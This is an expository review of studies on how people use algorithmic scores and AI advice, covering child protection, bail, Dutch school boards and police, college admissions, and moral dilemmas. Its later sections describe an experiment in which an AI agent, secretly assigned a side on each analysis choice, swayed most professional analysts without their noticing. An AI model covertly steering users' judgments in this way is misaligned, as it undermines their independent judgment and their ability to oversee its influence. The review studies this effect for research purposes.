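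For 11% of the children who should have had a score, the team tried to open it and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as children in the group without scores, which makes the findings more credible because the scores were missing by accident.

The total number of investigations did not rise, so the benefit must have come from choosing different families. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to a score, compared with 6% otherwise, even though the investigators did not use the scores. The discussion notes suggest why, as teams with access to a score wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised a long history that someone would otherwise have had to piece together, which may have left more attention for the new allegation. The gains were concentrated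 in harder cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. Without the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had significantly worse outcomes on the hospital index than other children, and Black children seemed to as well. With the score, these gaps shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command.

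They also found that, among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. This gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score. That would be a remarkable change, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23.

### Would the score have done better alone?

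The Colorado trial did not test overrides, because the score came with no recommendation. It also had no group in which the algorithm alone decided families' cases, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history.

Grimon and Mills simulated that missing group by applying a hypothetical rule, which investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, to the families whose teams had no score. Where the rule and the team agreed, they used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, an assumption that favours the algorithm. Where only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

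Under realistic assumptions, children did slightly better with the teams who had the score than with the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation. On child harm, the simulation supports only the weaker claim that the teams at least roughly matched a version of the algorithm given favorable assumptions. The case for keeping the teams is stronger on who gets investigated. The rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided teams did, with no sign that it would have reduced harm more for those groups.

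A second calculation tested whether the teams should have given high scores more weight. When teams could not see the score, the children with the maximum of 20 whom they decided not to investigate went on to suffer much more harm than average, so requiring an investigation in those cases might have helped. Such children did only slightly worse than average when teams could see the score, so those teams were apparently already catching most of the cases that a compulsory rule would have caught.

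### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20 and labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, but a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a software fault had caused some database queries to return zeros wrongly, so some of the scores shown were too high or too low. The fault made it possible to study how workers responded to wrong scores, which would have been unethical to show them deliberately.

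De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the tool should have shown through the end of 2017 and compared them with what the workers did. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, compared with 57% of those that it labelled mandatory by mistake.

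The workers used the tool without simply deferring to it. Once it was in place, their decisions followed the recalculated scores more closely than before. The researchers suspect it helped that the workers could still open the original records, which held the correct information, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed.

The results do not show that anyone noticed an error. A worker who read the records and gave the score only moderate weight would produce the same pattern without suspecting that anything was wrong. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. A score counts as correct here if it is the one the model should have displayed, regardless of what later happened to the child. There is some evidence that the workers' choices were sensible. When they investigated a case whose score was too low, the agency was much more likely to offer the family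 services, although offering services is also the agency's own decision. The 57% figure is also less encouraging than it looks, because workers still investigated most of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, though some of these may have warranted investigation for other reasons.

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran an earlier study of racial disparities in the same county with corrected data. If the agency had investigated every child whom the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

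This comparison is less even than the one for bail, because the hypothetical rule would have led to investigations of many more children than the workers investigated. But under a stricter rule that covered only the cases labelled mandatory, far fewer children would have been investigated than under the workers' decisions, and the gap would still have been 11.7 points. The difference in the number of children investigated therefore does not seem to explain the result.

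Little changed, though, from before the tool arrived, when the gap was already 7.8 points. The workers kept the tool from widening the disparity, which is worthwhile, but they did not do much to narrow it. Overrides also do not reliably limit disparities. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants.

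One Allegheny worker's reasoning shows why it is hard to tell whether such overrides are mistakes. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, the worker checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term ten years ago was irrelevant to the family's present situation. The tool used criminal records too, so the worker was not relying on information it lacked. Ignoring old convictions makes decisions less accurate if those convictions predict harm, but it may be fairer and reduce accuracy only slightly if they mainly reflect whom the police used to arrest.

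In the original study, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected version it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was better, and added that the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast between the courts and the child protection agencies comes from what each study compared. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had the algorithm with the algorithm alone, and did not measure how judges would have done without it. Grimon and Mills compared teams who had a score with teams who did not, and could only simulate decisions based on the score alone. The two results could both be true in the same office, because a tool can improve people's decisions and still do better on its own.

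The gap between judges and child protection workers is smaller when both are compared on the same question. A trial with one judge found no detectable effect from having a score, while a trial in Colorado found a modest benefit. Compared with the score alone, most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse, the judge in the trial did better, and the Colorado teams did roughly as well in a simulation. The Allegheny data give no clear answer on that comparison. The results are mixed, but they don't split clearly into judges doing badly and social workers doing well.

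The choice of outcome matters too, because an algorithm has an advantage when it is tested on the outcome it was trained to predict. The bail score was built to predict the same misconduct that the economists counted, which was also the only thing the law allowed judges to consider. The Colorado score lacked this advantage because it was built to predict foster care, while the researchers counted hospital visits.

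The most convincing explanation for the remaining difference between the two groups is that the social workers had important information the algorithm lacked. The Colorado score left out the new allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case. The bail judges had much less to add. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant, and hearings generally took less than five minutes. The information missing from their algorithm was mostly minor detail, and only a few judges could tell which details mattered. The Colorado algorithm lacked the text of the allegation because the county did not upload it to the state's servers, so the social workers' advantage may not last.

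Knowing what went into the score probably helped the Colorado workers, but it cannot explain the contrast by itself, because the bail judges were also trained in their scoring system and received a full list of its factors. The difference may depend on how obvious it is what a person should consider beyond the score. A social worker who knows that the score excludes today's phone call knows to think about that call. The information left out of the bail score includes an address, a missing telephone number and the defendant's race, so it is less obvious what a judge should consider.

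Group discussion might also have helped in Colorado, since a colleague can question a hunch before anyone acts on it. The trial could not test this, because every case went to a team. Larger teams seemed to benefit somewhat more from the score, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In Allegheny County, individual hotline workers made the initial decision and still did not follow many of the wrong scores, so that does not seem to require a group.

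There is less evidence that feedback helps. In laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told after each guess whether they were right, and considerably worse when they were not. Bail judges get no such feedback on the people they jail, and Angelova and colleagues suggest telling them regularly about released defendants who went on to misbehave. But the Colorado teams had no special feedback either, and the benefit of the score did not grow noticeably during the trial, so feedback does not explain why they did well. A lack of feedback could still help explain why experienced judges were no better than newer ones at overriding the algorithm.

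## How a recommendation changes the judgment of the person who reads it

A person who changes her mind after seeing an AI output may have learned something about the case. She may also have stopped reading the rest of the file, or realised that someone else will now share the blame if things go wrong. The decision can look the same whatever the reason, so researchers need a carefully designed study to tell these influences apart.

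### Evidence and four other influences

Suppose a benefits officer has read a claimant's file, and an AI system then flags the case. If the system is more likely to flag claimants who no longer qualify than those who still do, she should think it more likely that this claimant no longer qualifies. But if the flag is based only on facts she has already taken into account, it should not change her judgment.

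Four other effects can shift her judgment further than the evidence justifies, or in a different direction. One is automation bias, which might lead her to accept the flag despite a hospital letter in the file explaining why the claimant's post came back, or to never look for such a letter. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reviews research on aviation and healthcare, where this bias is well documented. Psychologists attribute it partly to a belief that machines are superior and partly to a reluctance to do demanding mental work.

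Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. An officer who sees a score of 72% might estimate 60%, whereas she might have estimated 45% if the same file had shown a score of 40%. Some of that difference is reasonable if the score carries information, so a good test of anchoring uses numbers that differ for arbitrary reasons.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. An officer might accept a flag on a claimant with a foreign name but question the same flag on one who reminds her of a neighbour.

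A recommendation can also protect the person who reads it from blame. Even if her estimate stays the same, this protection can change how sure she must be before she suspends a payment, because she may consider how each possible mistake would affect her personally as well as the harm to the claimant and the public.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The best evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own comes from Kentucky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, court staff used the same 12-question checklist to score defendants from 0 to 24. A staff member then phoned a judge, who could hear whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided within a few minutes.

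In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, while the share for high-risk defendants barely changed. The scoring stayed the same, so a judge who already knew that a defendant was moderate risk learned nothing more about him from the recommendation. This suggests that the recommendations did not affect decisions only by informing judges.

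Part of that rise may have a different cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the cut-offs between risk levels. Before the law, defendants just below 14 points were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above, partly because of the different label. The law widened this gap by 6.2 percentage points, to 12.7. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, the gap grew from 7.9 to 9.9 percentage points. This suggests that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the 14-point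 cut-off avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40% for borderline cases.

The estimate assumes that judges had used the levels equally often at both cut-offs, and it relies on less than three months of data from before the law. But a simpler check supports it. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so any judge could see they were low risk without hearing the label. Their chance of avoiding money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

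Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency less risky for judges. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

P(misconduct) · B > P(jail) · C

B is the harm to the judge if she releases someone without money bail and he misbehaves, and C is the harm to her if she requires money and he stays in jail because he cannot pay. Suppose half of those who must pay end up in jail, C is 1 and B is 5. She will then require money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame she would face for his misconduct, B falls to 2.5 and her threshold rises to 20%. She will now release a defendant with a 15% risk without requiring money, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

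McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature. Blame can also discourage leniency. Albright cites a school therapist who was reluctant to depart from a high-risk rating: "and you're just going to let them go?"

The results fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. The recommendation came from an elected legislature, so some judges may have followed it because they thought lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy. A few may also have followed it to avoid having to give a reason for an override. The study does show that recommendations affect decisions in some way other than by informing judges about risk.

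The size of the effect matters because a recommendation reflects a choice about values. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. It set the cut-off at 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, though the same checklist could have supported either number.

Research on other legal decisions has produced similar results, though none of it isolates the effect of the recommendation as well. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US immigration detention, which found that release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release, but the system's predictions changed at the same time. She also cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on cases where someone made an arithmetic mistake in calculating the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low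 still affected the sentences. Judges may have anchored on the recommended sentence, or they may have trusted the calculation.

### Unequal effects on Black and white defendants

Kentucky's recommendation was the same for everyone with the same score, but it helped white defendants more. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Albright (2024) found that it raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had fared about equally at low and moderate risk. Under the law, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants more often had high scores.

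The Intercept (2020) quotes one possible reason from Megan Stevenson, who had also studied the Kentucky law. She said that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black, which would be a clear example of selective adherence.

Albright suggests in a draft paper that this explains only a small part of the gap. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few, over 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright's analysis allowed the response to vary by judge, the racial gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the gap therefore arose because Black defendants more often came before judges who changed their practice less.

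Race could still be part of the reason those judges changed less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places, where leniency could attract more of it. But the relationship between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once she controls for whether the county is rural, so some other difference between urban and rural counties might explain it. Whatever the cause, a uniform recommendation created a racial gap that had hardly existed before.

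### Dutch school boards and the benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias by putting a score in conflict with other evidence. In their first experiment, 605 Dutch citizens imagined that they sat on a school board, which in the Netherlands can include parents and other volunteers, and had to choose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a member of the personnel staff and a score out of ten predicting her future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that human consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

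Few participants followed the score. When it came from an algorithm, 11.5% chose to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% when it came from consultants. The results were similar in a second experiment with 904 people (10.8% and 9.5%). In a third, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, significantly fewer followed the algorithm (4.8%) than the consultants (8.6%).

These results are evidence against the idea that people defer to anything a computer produces, but they do not show that participants used the score well. If the score really was 95% accurate, they may have given it too little weight. The experiments also made automation bias easy to avoid, because the contradictory evaluation appeared beside the score in the same short table, whereas a busy official may have to open another file to find it. Participants also had no experience of the algorithm being right, unlike pilots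 and hospital staff, who use reliable automation every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think this difference may explain the conflict with the earlier research, and that officials could become more deferential as they get used to accurate systems.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname. For others, her surname was El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when she had the Dutch name and 12.3% when she had the Moroccan one. The difference was just significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction, but it was not significant on the stricter two-sided test.

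The finding is weaker still for algorithms. When an algorithm produced the score, the figures were 10.6% for the Dutch name and 11.6% for the Moroccan one. When consultants produced it, the gap was much larger, at 6.2% and 12.9%, though the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. The design also has a problem, because the Moroccan name always went to the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants may have been readier to dismiss El Amrani whatever her score, which would be discrimination but not selective use of advice. Laboratory experiments by Green and Chen, cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, support selective adherence more directly. Lay participants in those experiments followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk.

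Among the civil servants, the pattern reversed. They dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had the Dutch one. The survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm that considered nationality, among other factors, to flag benefit applications, which staff then checked by hand. The authority wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly people with dual nationality, and demanded that they repay up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt and some broke up. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so human checking had not protected the families.

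A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the rates of following the algorithm (6.9%) and the consultants (8.8%) was small enough to be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal had probably made officials more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. That seems likely, but they had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. The participants may also have wanted to look fair, particularly as the panel had links to the government. Even if the scandal changed their behaviour, the survey cannot show how long the change lasted.

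### Police officers and escape routes

Professionals often have their own view before they see a recommendation. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how this affects their trust in the recommendation. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to help seal off the area around a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to wait for the suspects. Interviews with other officers had established which place most police would choose. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

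Officers' trust in the recommendation averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it matched the usual police view and 4.9 when it did not. The difference is statistically significant but modest, and average trust was above the middle of the scale even for the unexpected recommendations. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. This does not show that trust made them follow it, since an officer who already preferred the motorway would have reason both to trust a recommendation to go there and to follow it.

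Selten and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already thinks. The officers' behaviour could also be sensible. If experienced officers are usually right about where robbers go, a recommendation that contradicts them is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with them. The experiment had no correct answers, so it cannot show whether the officers trusted their own view too much. Either way, they would be a poor check on a system that makes the same mistakes they do. If they wrongly expect trouble in a neighbourhood and the system also predicts it there, the recommendation will reassure them.

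Explanations made no significant difference to trust. Recommendations that went against the usual view scored 4.98 with an explanation and 4.73 without one, while the other recommendations scored almost the same either way. A larger study might find a small effect. The explanations were very short, for example that waiting at a certain place would stop the suspects from escaping into the next town. An experienced officer could probably have worked that out from the map, so the result is weak evidence about explanations that tell people something they do not know.

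### Arbitrary scores in college admissions

The college admissions field experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* comes closest to a real-world test of anchoring. Researchers built two models to predict whether a selective American university would admit each of 19,545 applicants. The models worked in the same way and were about equally accurate, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. They gave different scores out of ten to 73% of the applicants. The researchers randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers saw.

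Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow consistently with the gap between the two scores, as it should have if officers were anchoring strongly on the number. There was also no clear effect among applicants who received a nine or ten from at least one model.

The experiment could still have missed an effect that matters to applicants. It rules out only effects larger than about one percentage point, and the university admitted about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed. An effect just under that limit would change such an applicant's chance of admission by nearly a quarter of its value.

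It is also unclear whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. They had good reason to do either, because the models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions, mostly from material the officers would read anyway, and had no access to recommendation letters. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation to admit or reject anyone. In laboratory research by Rastogi and colleagues, which the paper cites, people under time pressure did anchor on a score. The contrast suggests that anchoring depends on how much time and other information people have, but the admissions experiment did not vary either.

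### Over-trusting and ignoring at the same time

Of the effects considered here, the effect of being told what to do has the strongest support, because the Kentucky study separates it from the effect of the prediction. Protection from blame is a plausible explanation, though experiments that vary who is responsible test this explanation more directly. Automation bias is well established where people rely on dependable machines every day, but the Dutch experiments found no sign of it among people who were new to the system and could see the contrary evidence. The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, and anchoring has more support in the laboratory than in the one field experiment.

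Findings that people over-trust machines and findings that people ignore them seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. An override rate shows how often people disagree with a recommendation, but not what they would have done without it. Kentucky judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it, but the recommendation had increased lenient decisions by about half, which their override rate alone would not show.

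The same person can also make both mistakes. Suppose an official receives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Half of the 100 match her first impression of the case, but her impressions are no better than guesses, so ten of the wrong recommendations match and ten don't. She accepts all 50 that match. She rejects 30 of the other 50 more or less at random, so she throws out 24 correct recommendations to catch six wrong ones. A researcher would say that she trusts the system too much after studying only the first group, or too little after studying only the second. In all, she accepts 14 wrong recommendations and rejects 24 correct ones, which makes 38 mistakes, compared with 20 if she had accepted everything.

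People's trust also changes with experience. The admissions paper cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. Logg and colleagues found that laypeople often give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Staff in one office could do both, trusting a new system at first and abandoning it after a conspicuous failure.

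The Dutch experiments and the admissions study date from 2020 to 2022 and used single scores or one-line recommendations. Current AI systems are right more often and can give long arguments for their conclusions. People therefore have better reasons to follow them, but probably find it harder to notice when they are wrong. A 2025 hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, cited in the admissions paper, found that biased recommendations from language models did change people's decisions.

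## AI advice on questions with more than one defensible answer

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting the wrong recommendations that a person accepts. This method fails for judgment calls, which have more than one defensible answer. Many ethical choices are judgment calls, and so are some choices that look purely technical, such as which of two reasonable measures a study should use.

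### Measuring influence without a right answer

Researchers can still measure how much advice influences people by picking the AI's side at random, much as in the college admissions experiment. With two options, A and B, the influence of the advice is:

F = P(person chooses A | AI favours A) − P(person chooses A | AI favours B)

F is zero if the advice makes no difference and 100 percentage points if everyone follows it. The share of people who agree with the AI is harder to interpret, because if a fair coin decides which option the AI recommends, someone who ignores the advice will still match it half the time. In that case, F is twice the agreement percentage minus 100, so 86% agreement means an F of 72 points. If nobody deliberately picks the opposite of what the AI recommends, 72 choices in 100 follow the advice whichever option it favors. The other 28 would be the same either way, and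 half of them match the advice by chance.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin applied this method to expert work in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data, and asked them to do an analysis using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data work. The client was a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to expand or close it. The board required a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

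The analysts had to make four choices before they could estimate the gain. On each one, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding unwelcome results, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), gives the share of analysts who went with the agent on each:

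| Choice | Options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

Overall, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for F ran from 60 to 83 points.

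These choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. For example, farms taking the advice might harvest 6% more per hectare but spend 4% more. Their yield per hectare would easily pass the board's test, but their yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 2% and fail it. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the members are shorter of land or money.

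According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its side before the analyst did in 77% of decisions. Analysts who already had a view could still be swayed. In the 38 cases where an analyst had already expressed a preference, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. After building the model, Claude Code recommended a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted with a one-line reply.

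The Chinese site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. The experiment had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed moderate differences between them. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis, and all were new to the subject. An agronomist might have had firmer views about what productivity means. The agent was also instructed to argue for one side, which may have made it more insistent than usual.

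The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and late registration does this less well. The 72-point effect is too large to be plausibly explained by the choice of analysis, but late registration is a greater concern for borderline results.

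### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

One such borderline result concerns the advice to the board. A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured expanding the service or closing it. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured closure. In the registered analysis, the effect was 17 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that result was inconclusive too (23 points, p = 0.11).

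The researchers' explanation is that little remained to argue about by then, because an analyst's estimate was usually either above the board's threshold or below it. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices, which the agent had strongly influenced. Among analysts who recommended expansion or closure rather than a one-year trial, the leans the agent had been given predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main result, but it fits the way the task worked. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent had pushed the analyst toward expansion or closure would have missed most of its influence.

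### Whose reasons the analysts gave

Afterwards, without access to their conversation with the agent, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the other. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. Of the analysts, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

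The 15% figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it appears. People who are asked why they chose a method normally give the reason for it, whoever suggested it. A student who learned a proof from a textbook will give the proof without mentioning the textbook. An analyst can also reasonably think of a recommendation as her own after working on it for an hour.

There are better signs that the analysts could not tell how much the agent had affected them. None of them guessed that someone had assigned its preferences. Those who followed it on all four choices rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who departed from it at least once rated theirs at 73, so confidence did not indicate independence. Experts can misjudge such influence even without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings, and estate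 agents' valuations shifted as much as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The board's problem is more practical, because it receives a well-argued report and cannot tell that the same analyst would probably have argued for a different measure if the coin had landed the other way.

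### Analysts who chose to work without AI

Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Reviewers assessed everyone's work without knowing who had used the agent. Six of the 11 (55%) made a method or coding error that invalidated their result, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

The gap in errors is too large to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect which analysts declined to use AI, since they were not randomly assigned to groups. Even so, the agent very likely prevented some errors. If a cooperative banned it to protect its analysts' independence, their judgments might be more independent but rely on more faulty calculations.

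In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science worked on a hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of it, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and so completed less. These findings are compatible with those of the earlier study, which compared people with and without an agent rather than people who used one differently. An agent may reduce errors on average but still cause them for users who check too little.

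### Moral dilemmas

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) provided early evidence on moral choices. People tended to follow ChatGPT's advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them, according to the account in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). When a system's advice is inconsistent, which side a user hears depends partly on luck, much as it did for the analysts. The study dates from ChatGPT's first months. A more consistent model would remove that element of luck, but it would also give everyone the same advice.

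Venerina and colleagues, at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, compared advice from an AI with pressure from a group. Their 165 participants considered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a bridge to save five people from a runaway railcar. A control group answered without any influence. In a second group, each participant joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard a robotic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI, although an assistant was playing recordings. The voice gave one of these groups only an answer, and gave the other an answer with a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The scripted answers went against the usual moral view on 12 of the 18 dilemmas.

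The researchers measured how far each participant's answers were from reference answers, taking a smaller distance to mean more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human group. The AI with reasons had significantly more influence than the AI without them, and its difference from the human group was small enough to be due to chance. However, the researchers say the reference answers came from the control group but don't explain how. If they were simply that group's own answers, a small distance would suggest independence instead of conformity, so the results need a clearer replication.

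Participants also wrote down their answers privately after giving them aloud. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, so people often agreed in public with something they did not believe. The figure was 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. One participant said "A crowd might judge me" to explain the lack of pressure from the AI.

Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI that gave reasons genuinely changed people's moral views, and suggest that the change may last. The private answers are some evidence for the first claim, but the study had no follow-up to test the second. It also did not include a comparison in which people gave the reasons, so it cannot show whether reasons are more persuasive from an AI than from a person. Unlike the short explanations in the Dutch police experiment, an ethical principle may have given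 participants a consideration they had not thought of.

### Persuasion and deference

A person who is persuaded by an AI's recommendation, unlike one who defers to it, weighs the argument and changes her mind because of it. Both people can make the same choice and even write the same explanation, since the one who defers can repeat an argument she never examined.

In interviews from the Moscow study, one participant had thought an action categorically wrong but reconsidered when the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position. Another supposed that the AI had "all these moral norms uploaded into him", which sounds more like trust in an authority than persuasion by an argument.

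Varying the quality of the argument would better distinguish persuasion from deference. If half of the analysts heard a strong case for measuring yield per hectare and the other half heard a poor one, persuasion would lead more of the first group to choose it, while deference would affect both groups equally. Neither study did this, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their analysts "were persuaded or went along". Analysts who already had a view kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent disagreed, which shows some resistance. But in 39% of all decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so even analysts who considered its argument carefully usually heard only one side.

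One can reasonably argue that none of this matters much. People change their minds after hearing a good argument from a colleague, and nobody calls that a loss of judgment. The agent was honest, and following it did not make any particular report wrong, because both options were defensible. The analysts also had reason to treat its view as evidence. Suppose an analyst is evenly split between two methods, and her adviser picks the more suitable one 80% of the time. After hearing the adviser's preference, she should be 80% confident in that method. If a coin flip decides which method the adviser favors, she should stay at 50%, but these analysts had no way to know that the agent's side was chosen by a coin flip.

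This defence is fairly convincing for the choice of statistical method, where an AI system may well know more than the analyst, but much less so for the choice of what to measure. Statistical knowledge cannot show whether the farmers are shorter of land or of money, and the two measures can lead to opposite recommendations. In a real cooperative, an analyst who noticed the choice could ask the board or report both results. But an analyst who has heard a good argument for one measure and none for the other may not realise there is anything to ask.

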